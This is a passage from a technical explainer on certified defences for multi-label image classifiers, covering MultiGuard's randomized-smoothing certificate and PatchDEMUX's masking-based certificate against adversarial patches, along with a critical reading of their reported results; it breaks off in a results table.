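Let d be the number of true labels in the picture. If the certified intersection size is e, the k returned labels include at least e of the d true ones under every perturbation of L2 norm at most R. The value of e cannot exceed d or k. The theorem gives e for one picture and one radius, and e usually falls as R grows.

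### Arguing from too few survivors

Proving directly that at least e true labels survive would be hard, because different attacks may leave different true labels in the list. *MultiGuard* instead uses proof by contraposition. It assumes that an attack has left fewer than e true labels in the list and derives what must then be true of the label probabilities. If the probability bounds rule this out, no such attack exists.

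Suppose an image has four true labels, a classifier returns three labels, and the aim is to prove that at least two true labels stay in the list under attack. If an attack succeeds, the list contains at most one true label, so at least three true labels are missing and at least two false labels are present. Because the classifier returns the labels with the highest probabilities, no missing true label can have a higher probability than any false label in the list.

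If an attack leaves fewer than e true labels in the list, at least d − e + 1 true labels are missing from it and at least k − e + 1 false labels are in it. The most probable of those missing labels cannot be ahead of the least probable of those false ones. The attack is therefore ruled out if, for every set of d − e + 1 true labels and every set of k − e + 1 false labels, the most probable true label provably stays ahead of the least probable false label.

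There may be many such pairs of sets, but the proof only has to handle the one that is easiest for the attacker. That pair consists of the d − e + 1 true labels with the lowest probability bounds and the k − e + 1 false labels with the highest.

### Bounding a group of labels

The single-label limits already give one way to compare the two sets. The true label with the highest lower bound p keeps a probability of at least lo(p), and the false label with the lowest upper bound q reaches at most hi(q). If lo(p) is greater than hi(q), the attack fails.

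This comparison does not account for labels competing for places on each noisy copy, but the second kind of bound does. For a group of u true labels whose probabilities add up to at least P, let h(w) be the number of those labels that the base classifier names for any noisy picture w, divided by k'. The base classifier names only k' labels per picture, so h(w) lies between 0 and 1. The average of h(w) over noisy copies of the clean picture is at least P/k'.

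The next step is to find how low this average can fall after an attack. For a single function with the values 0 and 1, the Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics gives the answer, and *MultiGuard* proves a version for several functions whose sum never exceeds k'. Let f_X be the probability density of noisy copies of the clean picture, and f_Y that of noisy copies of the attacked one. Let W be the region where f_Y/f_X is at most some number μ, with μ chosen so that a noisy copy of the clean picture falls in W with probability P/k'. For Gaussian noise, W is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. The proof compares h with a function that is 1 inside W and 0 outside:

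average of h under f_Y − Pr(Y in W)
= ∫ outside W of h·f_Y − ∫ inside W of (1 − h)·f_Y
≥ μ · [∫ outside W of h·f_X − ∫ inside W of (1 − h)·f_X]
= μ · [average of h under f_X − Pr(X in W)] ≥ 0.

The inequality in the third line replaces f_Y with μ·f_X. Outside W, where f_Y is larger than μ·f_X, this can only shrink the first integral. Inside W, where f_Y is at most μ·f_X, it can only enlarge the integral that the formula subtracts. This last step requires 1 − h to be nonnegative, which the limit of k' labels per copy guarantees.

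A noisy copy of the attacked picture falls in W with probability lo(P/k'). The average of h therefore stays at or above lo(P/k'), and the group's label probabilities still add up to at least k'·lo(P/k'). The most probable label in the group has at least the average probability, which is

(k'/u) · lo(P/k').

The same reasoning gives an upper bound for false labels. If v false labels have probabilities that add up to at most Q, the least probable of them has a probability of at most (k'/v) · hi(Q/k') after the attack. Jia and colleagues had already used the k' = 1 case of this bound for rivals. *MultiGuard* extends it to longer lists per copy and adds the bound for true labels.

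The group bound can beat the single-label bound only if the group contains more than k' labels. A group of k' or fewer labels fits entirely within the k' predictions for a noisy copy, so its labels could all appear on the same copies and be absent from the rest. An attack that removes one label would then remove the others on the same copies. The group therefore needs at least two labels on VOC 2007, where k' is 1, and at least four on MS-COCO, where k' is 3. For an MS-COCO picture with three or fewer true labels, only the bound on false labels can benefit from grouping.

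### The theorem

The two kinds of bound together give the certified intersection size. Write p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_d for the lower bounds on the true labels' probabilities, and q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … for the upper bounds on the false labels' probabilities. Then e is the largest whole number from 1 to the smaller of d and k for which

max{ lo(p_e), max over u of (k'/u)·lo(P_u/k') } > min{ hi(q_s), min over v of (k'/v)·hi(Q_v/k') }.

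If no number satisfies the condition, e is 0. The remaining symbols are:

- s = k − e + 1, the number of false labels that must enter the list if fewer than e true labels survive.
- P_u = p_e + … + p_{e+u−1}, the sum of u lower bounds starting with the e-th, where u runs from 1 to d − e + 1.
- Q_v = q_{s−v+1} + … + q_s, the sum of the v smallest upper bounds among the s largest, where v runs from 1 to s.

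After any allowed attack, at least one of the true labels that would have to drop out still has at least the probability on the left side. The s false labels cannot all have probabilities above the right side. Both sides depend on R through lo and hi, so a larger radius lowers the left side and raises the right.

The theorem holds regardless of the base classifier's architecture or training. The group lemma also holds if the base classifier returns fewer than k' labels on some copies, so the base classifier could use a threshold rule with a maximum list length. The smoothed classifier, however, must return exactly k labels, because otherwise a true label could disappear without a false one replacing it, and the counting argument would fail.

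If k' = k = 1 and the picture has one true label, then e, s, u and v must all be 1. The group bounds then equal the single-label bounds, and the condition reduces to lo(p₁) > hi(q₁). Solving for R gives R < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₁)), which is the result of Cohen and colleagues. If the picture has two true labels and k' = k = 1, the theorem can prove that one of the two always comes first, which the single-label result cannot express. If the picture has one true label, k' = 1 and k is larger than 1, the theorem gives the 2019 certificate for one label in a list.

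On VOC 2007 at a radius of 0.5, removing the group bounds lowered certified recall from 66.4% to 48.8%. This is slightly below the 51.6% from the separate certificates, probably because the 2019 method has its own group bound for rivals. The main gain over the 2019 method therefore seems to depend on the group bounds.

### Two labels that protect each other

Suppose a picture shows a person and a cup, and the noise level σ and the radius R are both 0.5, so R/σ is 1. The base classifier predicts one label for each noisy copy, and the smoothed classifier returns one label. *Person* and *cup* each have a label probability of at least 0.45, and the most probable false label has a probability of at most 0.06.

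The single-label bound gives lo(0.45) = Φ(−0.126 − 1) = 0.130 for each true label. The false label can reach hi(0.06) = Φ(−1.555 + 1) = 0.290. Since 0.130 is less than 0.290, this comparison cannot certify any of the true labels.

Together, the two true labels appear on at least 90% of the noisy copies. The attack can lower this share to no less than lo(0.90) = Φ(1.282 − 1) = 0.611. At least one of the two labels must keep at least half of that, or 0.305. This exceeds 0.290, so one true label is certified. If an attacker shifted almost all the remaining votes from *person* to *cup*, *cup* would be even further ahead of the false label.

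The single-label bounds alone certify at least one true label up to a radius of about 0.36. The group bound extends this to about 0.51.

The advantage over separate certificates depends on the length of the final list. Suppose the second-strongest false label has a probability of at most 0.015, which the attack can raise to 0.121. The certified numbers of true labels at a radius of 0.5 are then:

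| Labels returned (k) | Certifying each label separately | Certifying the labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

When the list has three places, an attacker can push out a true label only by raising two false labels above it. The weaker false label can reach at most 0.121, while each true label keeps at least 0.130. The individual bounds therefore guarantee that both true labels stay in the list, and the joint certificate adds nothing. The joint certificate helps with shorter lists because it can guarantee that one of the two true labels stays without identifying which.

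### Estimating the probabilities

The theorem requires bounds on label probabilities, and nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network. The algorithm therefore draws n noisy copies of the image, runs the base classifier on each and counts how many copies receive each label. The default n is 1,000, whereas Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 for certification.

The count for one label follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson method uses this count to compute a lower or upper bound on the underlying probability. The lower bound is the probability at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have only a small preset chance. The upper bound is the probability at which a count at least as low as the observed one would have only a small preset chance.

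The bounds for all c labels must hold at the same time. The Bonferroni correction gives each bound a failure probability of α/c, so the chance that any of them fails is at most α, even though the counts depend on one another. With α = 0.001 and the 20 labels of VOC 2007, each bound may fail with probability 0.00005.

The correction lowers the bound only slightly. If a label appears on 450 of 1,000 copies, its lower bound is about 0.39 with the correction and 0.40 without it. The limited number of copies has a larger effect. To reach the example's lower bound of 0.45, a label would need to appear on about 512 of 1,000 copies. Two labels cannot both appear that often when each copy receives only one. With 10,000 copies, about 4,700 appearances each would be enough.

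Adding separate lower bounds also wastes some information. If *person* and *cup* each appear on 480 of 1,000 copies, their lower bounds are about 0.42 and add up to 0.84. When k' is 1, the number of copies with either label is binomial, and a direct bound from 960 copies would be about 0.93. The algorithm doesn't use such direct bounds, which would require fixing the groups in advance or correcting for a larger number of bounds.

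For false labels, the algorithm does use the fact that the label probabilities add up to k'. The false labels' probabilities can total at most k' minus the sum of the true labels' lower bounds, so this difference caps every Q_v. If a picture's only true label appears on all 1,000 copies, its lower bound is about 0.990. Each false label has an upper bound of about 0.010 even though no copy received it, and the bounds for three of them add up to 0.030. The cap reduces this sum to 0.010.

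This is also the most favourable case for certification with the default VOC 2007 settings, and it gives a maximum radius of about 1.5. Increasing n to 10,000 would raise the maximum only to about 1.9, because the lower bound approaches 1 slowly.

The upper bound is a quantile of a beta distribution. For a label that appears on m of the n copies, the parameters should be m + 1 and n − m, as Jia and colleagues print them, but *MultiGuard* prints m and n − m + 1, possibly a misprint. Its version gives the bound for a count of m − 1 and is undefined for a label that never appears. With 1,000 copies the difference is only about 0.001, but code that followed *MultiGuard*'s formula would not have the stated confidence.

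After computing the bounds, the algorithm finds e by binary search. This works because a larger e leaves only weaker true labels on the left side of the condition and stronger false labels on the right, so if the condition fails for one value of e, it also fails for every higher value. The bounds don't depend on R, so one set of noisy copies is enough to compute e for every radius.

### What remains unproven

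When e is smaller than d, the certificate doesn't specify which labels survive. In the example with one returned label, an attacker may be able to remove *person* with one perturbation and *cup* with another. A guarantee that either the person or the cup will be reported wouldn't help a robot that has to notice people.

The user can check *person* alone by substituting it for the set of true labels in the theorem, which holds for any fixed set of labels. *Cup* then becomes a rival, and the two labels no longer protect each other. With one or two returned labels, the theorem would again certify nothing in the example at a radius of 0.5.

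All the true labels are proven to survive only if e equals d, which is impossible when the picture has more true labels than the classifier returns. The proof also depends on the weakest true label, because when e = d the group on the left side of the condition contains only that label, and the other true labels cannot help meet the condition.

If e of the k returned labels are guaranteed to be true, at most k − e can be false, but the attacker may be able to choose which false ones appear. A classifier that returns three labels for a picture with two true ones always includes a false label, even without an attack. An attacker may be able to make that label *knife* while both true labels stay in the list and the certificate remains valid.

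The certificate also applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, which uses exact label probabilities. A deployed system must estimate the list from a limited number of copies and may choose wrongly between two labels with nearly equal counts. Jia and colleagues provide a prediction procedure that abstains if neighbouring labels in the ranking have counts that are too close, but it assumes one label per copy. The algorithm in *MultiGuard* computes only e, so a system with a larger k' would need its own test for close counts.

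Computing e for the true labels requires knowing them, which is possible on a test set but not for a new photograph. A user could instead compute e for the labels predicted for the new photograph, choosing them with a separate set of noisy copies to avoid biasing the bounds. The theorem would then prove that at least e of these labels are also predicted for every picture within distance R, including the original if an attacker had altered the photograph by no more than R. It would not show whether the shared labels are correct.

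## MultiGuard's results: how noise and list length trade clean accuracy for robustness

*MultiGuard* compares its joint certificate with label-by-label certificates, then varies the noise level and the two list lengths. The results show how accuracy on unaltered images trades off against provable robustness across these settings. The paper has no scores for an undefended classifier, so readers can't determine from these experiments how much accuracy they would lose by adopting the defence.

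### Set-up and scores

Each experiment uses 500 pictures from one dataset. By default, σ = 0.5 and each picture gets 1,000 noisy copies, with k' = 1 and k = 3 on VOC 2007, and k' = 3 and k = 10 on the other two datasets. Training for the base classifiers uses batches of 32 pictures and adds Gaussian noise to every picture before each network update.

All three scores come from the certified intersection size e. For a picture with d true labels,

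- certified precision is e/k,
- certified recall is e/d,
- certified F1 is 2e/(d + k).

The score for a dataset is the average over its pictures. When a picture shows a person and a cup and the classifier returns three labels, a certificate that covers one of the two correct labels gives a precision of 33%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of 40%. If the certificate covers both, recall is 100%, but precision is only 67% because the third label must be false.

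Pictures in VOC 2007 have few labels, which limits precision to about 47% and F1 to a little above 60%.

### Results at a radius of 0.5

On VOC 2007, the paper gives these scores against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.5:

| Certificate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint certificate | 31.3% | 66.4% | 42.6% |
| Label by label, after Jia and colleagues | 24.3% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
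| Joint certificate without the group bounds | 23.6% | 48.8% | 31.8% |

Multiplying precision by three gives the average number of certified labels per image. Over 500 images, the joint certificate covers about 470 true labels, compared with about 365 for the label-by-label method and about 354 for the joint certificate without its group bounds.

The paper omits error bars on the grounds that its results are formal guarantees. But each guarantee applies to a single image, and a different sample of 500 images would give somewhat different averages. A 14.8-point gap in recall is too large to be due to sampling, but the 2.8-point gap between the last two rows could be.

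The reported F1 scores do not quite fit the stated definition, which averages F1 over pictures. When the number of true labels varies, that average is always lower than the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. For example, suppose MultiGuard predicts three labels for each of two pictures, one with one true label and the other with two, and all three true labels are guaranteed to stay in the predictions. The F1 scores are 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.65, while the harmonic mean of average precision (0.5) and average recall (1) is 0.67. Given the reported precision and recall, the joint certificate's average F1 could be at most about 41.5%. The printed 42.6% instead matches the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall, up to rounding, and the F1 scores in the other rows follow the same pattern.

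The gain in recall is also larger than is possible under the definitions. With k' = 1, the joint certificate and the certificate of Jia and colleagues are identical for a picture with one true label, so the gain should come only from pictures with two or more. In those pictures, one extra certified label raises recall by at most 50 points. The joint certificate covers 0.21 more labels per picture, so average recall should rise by at most about 10.5 points.

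Both discrepancies would disappear if the scores were pooled, with all certified labels in the sample divided by all true labels. Pooling would also make the ratio of recall to precision the same for every method tested on the same pictures. That ratio is 2.12 in the first two rows and 2.07 in the third, so the test without group bounds may have used a different sample. If the scores are pooled, the certificate covers 66.4% of all true labels, and pictures with many labels affect that figure most. Unreported differences in how the label-by-label method was run could also explain the gain in recall, but not the F1 scores.

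For MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, the supplement to *MultiGuard* plots curves for radii up to 1 but gives no numerical values. The joint certificate again does better than the label-by-label method on all three scores. The comparison may be less even than on VOC 2007, because the label-by-label method allows only one label per noisy copy, while the joint certificate allows three by default on these datasets. Part of the difference could come from this larger k' rather than from certifying labels together.

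### The score at radius zero

The curves start at R = 0, which the paper treats as performance without attacks. Even there, the certificate relies on bounds estimated from 1,000 copies, so it can miss true labels that the smoothed classifier returns.

Suppose the base classifier names *person* on 900 copies of a VOC 2007 picture, *cup* on 50, *bowl* on 20 and *knife* on 15, and only the person and the cup are actually in the picture. The three returned labels are *person*, *cup* and *bowl*, so recall is 100%. The algorithm can certify both true labels only if the lower bound for *cup* exceeds the upper bound for *knife*. The bounds are about 0.027 and 0.036, so it certifies only one label and reports a recall of 50%. With 10,000 copies in the same proportions, the bounds would be about 0.042 and 0.020, and the reported recall would be 100%.

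The starting point of each curve therefore probably understates the defended classifier's clean accuracy somewhat, and the certified gap is probably somewhat wider than the curves show.

### The noise level

*MultiGuard* tests σ at 0.25, 0.5 and 1. On all three datasets, more noise lowers every score at R = 0 but makes the scores decline more slowly as R grows.

The slower decline follows from the theorem, in which the radius appears only as R/σ. Doubling σ would double every certified radius if the label probabilities stayed the same, but they change because a network recognizes less in a noisier image.

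Adding noise lowers the number of copies on which the base classifier must name a true label, but makes the label harder to recognize on each copy. For a VOC 2007 picture with one true label, the classifier has to name that label on about 940 of 1,000 copies at σ = 0.25 to guarantee a certificate at R = 0.5, however the remaining copies are labelled. The number falls to about 690 at σ = 0.5 and about 490 at σ = 1. More noise may therefore make a large, obvious object easier to certify, but it may also hide a small object so that its label drops out of the predicted set even without an attack.

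Low noise also caps the radius that can be certified, however good the network is. The maximum is about 1.5 under the VOC 2007 defaults, 0.75 at σ = 0.25 and 3.0 at σ = 1, so the curve for σ = 0.25 must reach zero by R = 0.75. A user who expects perturbations of norm 1 has to use more noise or a different defence.

### Labels per noisy copy

Raising k' improves the scores at R = 0 but makes them fall faster as R grows. In the supplement, k' values of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same pattern on MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE as on VOC 2007.

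Allowing more labels per copy gives a better start because a picture can contain several objects. If the base classifier can name only one label per copy, it may name *person* nearly every time and almost never *cup*, so *cup* has a label probability close to that of the false labels. With three labels per copy, *cup* can appear on most copies alongside *person*.

One of the two causes of the faster decline is that when a picture has fewer true labels than k', the base classifier must fill the spare places with false labels, which gives them votes they would not otherwise have. For example, suppose a VOC 2007 picture has one true label, and the base classifier returns it for every noisy copy at σ = 0.5 and k = 3. The certified radius is about 1.5 with k' = 1. With k' = 3, it is at most about 1.17, and it reaches that value only if the same two false labels fill the spare places every time.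 If the base classifier spreads the spare places evenly over the other 19 labels, the radius is about 0.85.

The other cause is that the group bound weakens even when the label probabilities stay the same. In the earlier example of a person and a cup, each with a label probability of 0.45, raising k' from 1 to 2 lowers the group bound from 0.305 to 0.130, which is no better than the bound for either label alone.

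### Length of the final list

A longer final list raises recall at every radius R because it includes every label on the shorter list. It lowers precision on unaltered images because most of the added labels are false, but precision declines more slowly as R grows than with a shorter list. F1 shows the same trade-off.

The effect on the certificate is clearest for an image with one true label. The figures below are for σ = 0.5, k' = 1, 20 classes and 1,000 noisy copies.

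| Labels returned (k) | Copies that guarantee a certificate at R = 0.5 | Largest possible radius | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 885 | 1.17 | 100% |
| 3 | about 690 | 1.50 | 33% |
| 5 | about 575 | 1.65 | 20% |

Sampling limits the radius for a single returned label to 1.17, because 1,000 copies cannot give a lower bound above about 0.990, and 0.5 · Φ⁻¹(0.990) is about 1.17. Longer lists allow larger radii because an attacker has to raise several false labels at once.

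Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra labels. Going from one label to three adds about 0.33 to the largest radius, and going from three to five adds 0.15. On this picture, precision falls from 100% to 33% and then to 20%, even without an attack.

Precision declines more slowly for longer lists partly because each lost label is a smaller share of the list. If an attack can remove one of two true labels, precision falls from 67% to 33% in a list of three, but only from 20% to 10% in a list of ten, although the attacker removed half of the true labels in both cases. Recall is the better score for comparing list lengths because its denominator is the number of true labels. But recall ignores false labels, so a classifier that returned all 20 VOC 2007 labels for every picture would have perfect certified recall and be useless.

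### Number of copies and confidence

Certified scores rise with the number of noisy copies, n, until more copies make little difference. With one returned label and σ = 0.5, the largest possible radius on VOC 2007 is about 0.66 for 100 copies, 1.17 for 1,000, 1.55 for 10,000 and 1.86 for 100,000. Each step takes ten times as much computation. At R = 0.5, further copies mainly help borderline labels.

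The error probability α matters far less. Raising or lowering it tenfold from its default of 0.001 moves the limit of 1.17 by only about 0.04. *MultiGuard* finds the scores insensitive to α once it is small, and *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also calls α's effect on the certified radius negligible. A user can therefore demand high confidence while losing almost no certified labels.

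The computation is still heavy compared with that of an undefended classifier, which runs its network once per picture. Single-label experiments still need similar sample sizes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) used 2,000 noisy copies per ImageNet picture as its reference, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. The paper argues that this is wasteful when most inputs are clean, and proposes a substitute that takes less computation. The substitute limits how often certification fails across test pictures, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof for each picture.

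### Training with noise

*MultiGuard* also compares base classifiers trained with and without noise on all three datasets and finds that training with noise makes the smoothed classifier substantially more robust. The supplement shows the size of the effect only as curves.

Training with noise helps the base classifier recognize noisy copies, which raises the probabilities of true labels. It can therefore improve the scores at R = 0 and at larger radii together, whereas changing σ, k' or k mostly raises one score and lowers the other. Noise training may make the base classifier worse on clean images, but the smoothed classifier only runs it on noisy copies.

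### No undefended baseline

*MultiGuard* estimates clean accuracy only for the defended classifier, so a reader cannot use it to compute the loss in clean accuracy. Its curves for the network trained without noise also describe a smoothed classifier, and they show how that network performs on noisy copies of images, which it was not trained on. Using these curves as the undefended baseline would make the loss look too small, or even negative.

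Scores from other work on the asymmetric loss cannot fill the gap either, because researchers usually report mean average precision for these networks, and that cannot be converted into scores for a list of fixed length.

A suitable baseline would be a network of the same design, trained on clean pictures and tested once on each of the same 500 pictures without added noise. If it also returned three labels, the difference between its results and the smoothed classifier's would measure the loss from smoothing. A user switching from a classifier that selects labels by threshold would also lose precision, because the smoothed classifier always returns three labels. The published results do not give the size of either loss.

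### How small a radius of 0.5 is

The paper does not state its image resolution, which determines how much a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 changes a typical pixel. If the perturbation is spread evenly over a 448 by 448 colour image, a common size in multi-label work, it changes each colour value by about 0.16 on the 0 to 255 scale.

An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so an attacker who has to submit one cannot make this change. Within the same limit, the attacker could change about 16,000 of the picture's values (2.7%) by one step each.

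The noise added for certification is far larger than the perturbations the certificate covers. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an image of this size has an L2 norm of about 388, more than 700 times the certified radius. The two norms do not measure equal harm, because the noise has a random direction while an attacker chooses the most damaging one. But the classifier must classify every image with this much noise added, including images that no one has attacked.

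## PatchDEMUX: certifying labels against an adversarial patch

Jacob and colleagues designed PatchDEMUX for patch attacks, which MultiGuard's certificate does not cover. It runs an existing single-label patch defence on each label separately, then uses the fact that one patch can occupy only one place to prove a stronger result. PatchDEMUX could use any single-label defence with a certificate against patches, but all the published results use PatchCleanser.

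### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses masks to blank out parts of the image before it reaches the network. If a mask covers the whole patch, the attacker's pixels have no effect. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they have to try masks all over the image and then decide which prediction to trust.

The set of masks must cover every patch position, meaning that wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely. Trying a mask at every pixel would be too slow, since a 24 by 24 mask has about 40,000 possible positions in a 224 by 224 picture. PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger masks. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, the spacing s and the mask width m are

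s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉ and m = p + s − 1.

The extra s − 1 pixels of width ensure that a patch that sticks out of one mask fits inside the next. With n = 448, p = 64 (about 2% of the image) and k = 6, the spacing is 65 pixels and the masks are 128 pixels wide. Each of the 36 masks covers about 8% of the image, four times the area of the patch.

In the first round, the defence applies each mask in turn and runs the network on every masked image. If all the predictions agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set in turn as a second one. If all the two-mask predictions for a given first mask agree, the defence returns their answer. If no first mask passes this test, it returns the majority answer from the first round.

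A majority vote would be unsafe because only a few masks cover the patch. The other masked images still contain it, so the attacker may control most of the first-round predictions.

### Why correct two-mask predictions are enough

To certify a test picture, PatchCleanser runs the network on the unaltered picture with every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. With 36 masks, there are 666 combinations. If the network is right on all of them, no patch of the assumed size can make the defended classifier wrong.

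The proof relies on the fact that the attacked picture differs from the original only inside the patch. Once a mask covers the patch, the two masked pictures are identical and so are the predictions. The defence could therefore return a wrong answer in only three ways, and Xiang and colleagues rule out each of them:

- All first-round predictions agree on a wrong answer. This can't happen, because at least one mask covers the patch and its prediction is right.
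- A dissenting mask with a wrong answer passes the second round. This can't happen either, because one of the second masks covers the patch and produces a right answer, which breaks the agreement.
- The defence falls back on a wrong majority. In that case, the mask that covers the patch is a dissenter with the right answer. All its second-round predictions are right, so the defence would already have returned that answer.

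Unlike MultiGuard's certificate, PatchDEMUX's involves no sampling and has no probability of error. It is still conservative, because a single wrong two-mask prediction makes certification fail even if no patch could turn that mistake into a wrong final answer.

As in MultiGuard, certification needs the true label. Xiang and colleagues state that they do not aim to guarantee the answer for an individual new picture. They assume that the defender's estimate of the patch size is large enough. The attacker may know everything about the defence.

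PatchCleanser correctly classifies 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet images, and provably classifies 62.1% correctly against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Most earlier certified defences used networks in which each internal feature depends on only a small region of the image, so that a patch can corrupt only a few features. This also gives the networks less information about each object, and the best of them reached a clean accuracy of only about 55%. PatchCleanser alters only the input and works with any classifier, so a multi-label version can start from an accurate existing network.

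### A yes-or-no question for each label

PatchDEMUX treats an 80-label classifier as 80 yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label. The *cup* classifier outputs yes if the *cup* score reaches a given threshold. PatchDEMUX runs PatchCleanser's two rounds on each classifier separately and returns every label whose final output is yes.

PatchCleanser needs only one multi-label network because each run of the network scores all 80 labels. Single-label defences that require a special architecture would need a separate network for each label.

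Certification also goes label by label and produces three counts for each picture:

- TP, the number of true labels with a certificate,
- FN, the number of true labels without one,
- FP, the number of absent labels without one.

Certified precision is TP/(TP + FP) and certified recall is TP/(TP + FN). Suppose an MS-COCO picture shows a person, a cup, a knife and a chair, and certification succeeds for every true label except *knife* and for 74 of the 76 absent labels. Whatever the patch, the classifier then finds at least three of the four true labels and adds at most two false ones, so certified recall is 3/4 and certified precision is 3/5. For a whole dataset, Jacob and colleagues add up the counts over all pictures before dividing.

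These certificates cover each label separately, so *cup* and *knife* both count as lost even if a patch has to be on the left side of the picture to remove one and on the right to remove the other.

### One patch cannot be in two places

Location-aware certification corrects this by recording where each label is vulnerable. For a given label, a mask is safe if the network predicts the label correctly under every pair of masks that includes it. Jacob and colleagues prove that a patch inside a safe mask cannot change the prediction for that label.

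The argument resembles the earlier proof. The safe mask covers the patch, so its first-round prediction is right. If the majority prediction is right, no mask with a minority prediction can pass the second round, because adding the safe mask always produces the right answer. If the majority prediction is wrong, the safe mask is in the minority, and all its second-round predictions are right. Because there are only two possible answers, the defence must then return the right one.

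For each mask, the procedure next counts the uncertified true labels for which that mask is unsafe. The highest count is the largest number of true labels that a single patch might remove, and it replaces FN. The remaining uncertified true labels move to TP. The same calculation for absent labels gives a smaller FP.

Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a dog, a bicycle and people. None of the three labels has its own certificate, so certified recall is zero. *Dog* and *bicycle* are vulnerable to a patch in the bottom left corner, but *people* is vulnerable only near the top, so the highest count for any mask is two. At least one of the three labels therefore survives every patch, which raises certified recall to 1/3.

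Like MultiGuard's joint certificate, the guarantee does not identify which label survives. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2024), in *WIP*, use a similar example to describe an earlier version of the method. In that example, no mask is unsafe for more than one of the three labels, so at least two survive.

Location-aware certification applies only to an attacker with one patch, because two patches could be in different places at once. The label-by-label certificates can cover several patches if the single-label defence does.

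### The reported worst case combines two locations

The patch location that could remove the most true labels may differ from the one that could add the most false labels. In their main location-aware scores, Jacob and colleagues use the worst location for each kind of error, even if no single patch could occupy both. The resulting bound is valid but lower than necessary.

PatchDEMUX also reports scores for attackers who put the patch in a single location. On MS-COCO, certified average precision is 44.9 for the combined worst case, 46.0 if the attacker picks the location that could remove the most true labels, and 49.5 if the attacker picks the one that could add the most false labels. The two higher scores don't hold against every attacker, because a patch elsewhere might do more overall damage.

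The attacker who threatens the most true labels uses only one location per picture, so a certificate that uses the same masks and holds against a patch at any one location could score at most 46.0. Allowing two locations therefore lowers the reported score by at most about one point.

Attacks that add labels do less harm in this comparison because recall ignores false positives. Losing a true label lowers both recall and precision.

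### Why small objects are hard to certify

The masking rules can make the defended classifier miss a small object even when nobody has attacked the picture. Suppose a picture contains one small cup, and the network reports *cup* only when part of the cup is visible. If one of the 36 masks hides the cup, the first round produces 35 yes answers and one no. The second round adds more masks to the picture in which the cup is already hidden, so all the answers are no. The defence then accepts the single no from the first round and omits *cup*, despite the 35 correct answers.

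An attack that adds a false cup can produce the same pattern. If the attacker prints a cup on the patch, the network reports *cup* unless a mask covers the patch. The defence must return no in that case, so it also returns no for the real cup.

This conflict doesn't depend on masking. Suppose a picture without a cup has a certificate that no patch can make the classifier add the label "cup". The certificate covers even a patch that looks exactly like a real cup. A real cup that looked the same in that place would produce the same pixels, so the classifier would have to leave the label out.

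Certification fails for larger objects too, because it tests two masks at a time. If the network reports an object only when part of it is visible, the possible outcomes for a true label are:

| Masks needed to hide the object | Defended prediction on the clean picture | Certificate for the label alone | Location-aware certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Omits the label | Fails | Cannot help |
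| Two | Includes the label | Fails | May help |
| More than two | Includes the label | Succeeds | Not needed |

For objects in the middle row, certification fails more often than clean prediction does. With 128-pixel masks, at least one mask completely covers any object that fits in a 64-pixel square. No single mask can cover an object 200 pixels wide, but two neighbouring masks can hide most of it. Two masks can also hide two small cups in different parts of the picture, while a single mask leaves one of them visible.

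Location-aware certification can't help when one mask gives a wrong answer whichever other mask it is paired with. Every mask in the set then belongs to a failing pair, so none is safe.

Real networks do not follow the table exactly. A mask that hides only a dog's head may make the network drop the label *dog*, and the network may still predict *fork* when a mask hides the fork but not the plate beside it. Lowering the threshold makes true labels easier to certify, because the network keeps them on weaker evidence, but more absent labels then reach the threshold on some masked pictures and lose their certificates.

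### The 2024 precursor

Jacob and colleagues called the system Multi-Label PatchCleanser in their 2024 paper. They tested it on the MS-COCO validation images with a ResNet, a threshold of 0.8, 36 masks and a patch covering about 2% of the image.

| Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean pictures | 88.1% | 79.2% |
| Defended, clean pictures | 92.7% | 61.8% |
| Certified label by label | 47.4% | 38.6% |
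| Location-aware certification, worst case | 49.9% | 40.0% |

On clean images, the defence lowers recall by more than 17 points, raises precision by almost five, and lowers F1 from about 83 to 74. The masking rules can explain the changes in both recall and precision, because they remove any label whose evidence lies under a single mask, whether the label is true or false. Jacob and colleagues similarly suggested that masks hide small objects that the undefended network sometimes confuses with one another, but they wanted more experiments to test this.

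Absent labels rarely fail certification, even though certified precision is only 47.4%. At that precision, there are about 1.1 uncertified absent labels for each certified true one. Using the two published averages for the number of labels per MS-COCO picture, this comes to between 1.2 and 1.6 uncertified absent labels per picture, or about 2% of all absent labels. By comparison, 61% of true labels lack a certificate. Certified precision is low because absent labels far outnumber true ones, so even a small failure rate produces many possible false positives.

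The results also vary greatly between labels. Jacob and colleagues computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier:

| Label | Undefended | Defended, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.961 | 0.952 | 0.858 |
| Toaster | 0.333 | 0.158 | 0.013 |

The network was already bad at finding toasters, and the defence halved its clean score on that label. Almost none of the remaining performance is certified. Such cases are hard to see in the pooled scores, because common labels such as *person* contribute many more examples.

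### Results against a 2% patch

For PatchDEMUX, Jacob and colleagues added a vision transformer and measured average precision over many thresholds instead of using a single threshold. All the scores below are for 36 masks and a patch covering about 2% of the image.

| Average precision | Transformer, MS-COCO | ResNet, MS-COCO | Transformer, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 91.1 | 87.6 | 96.1 |
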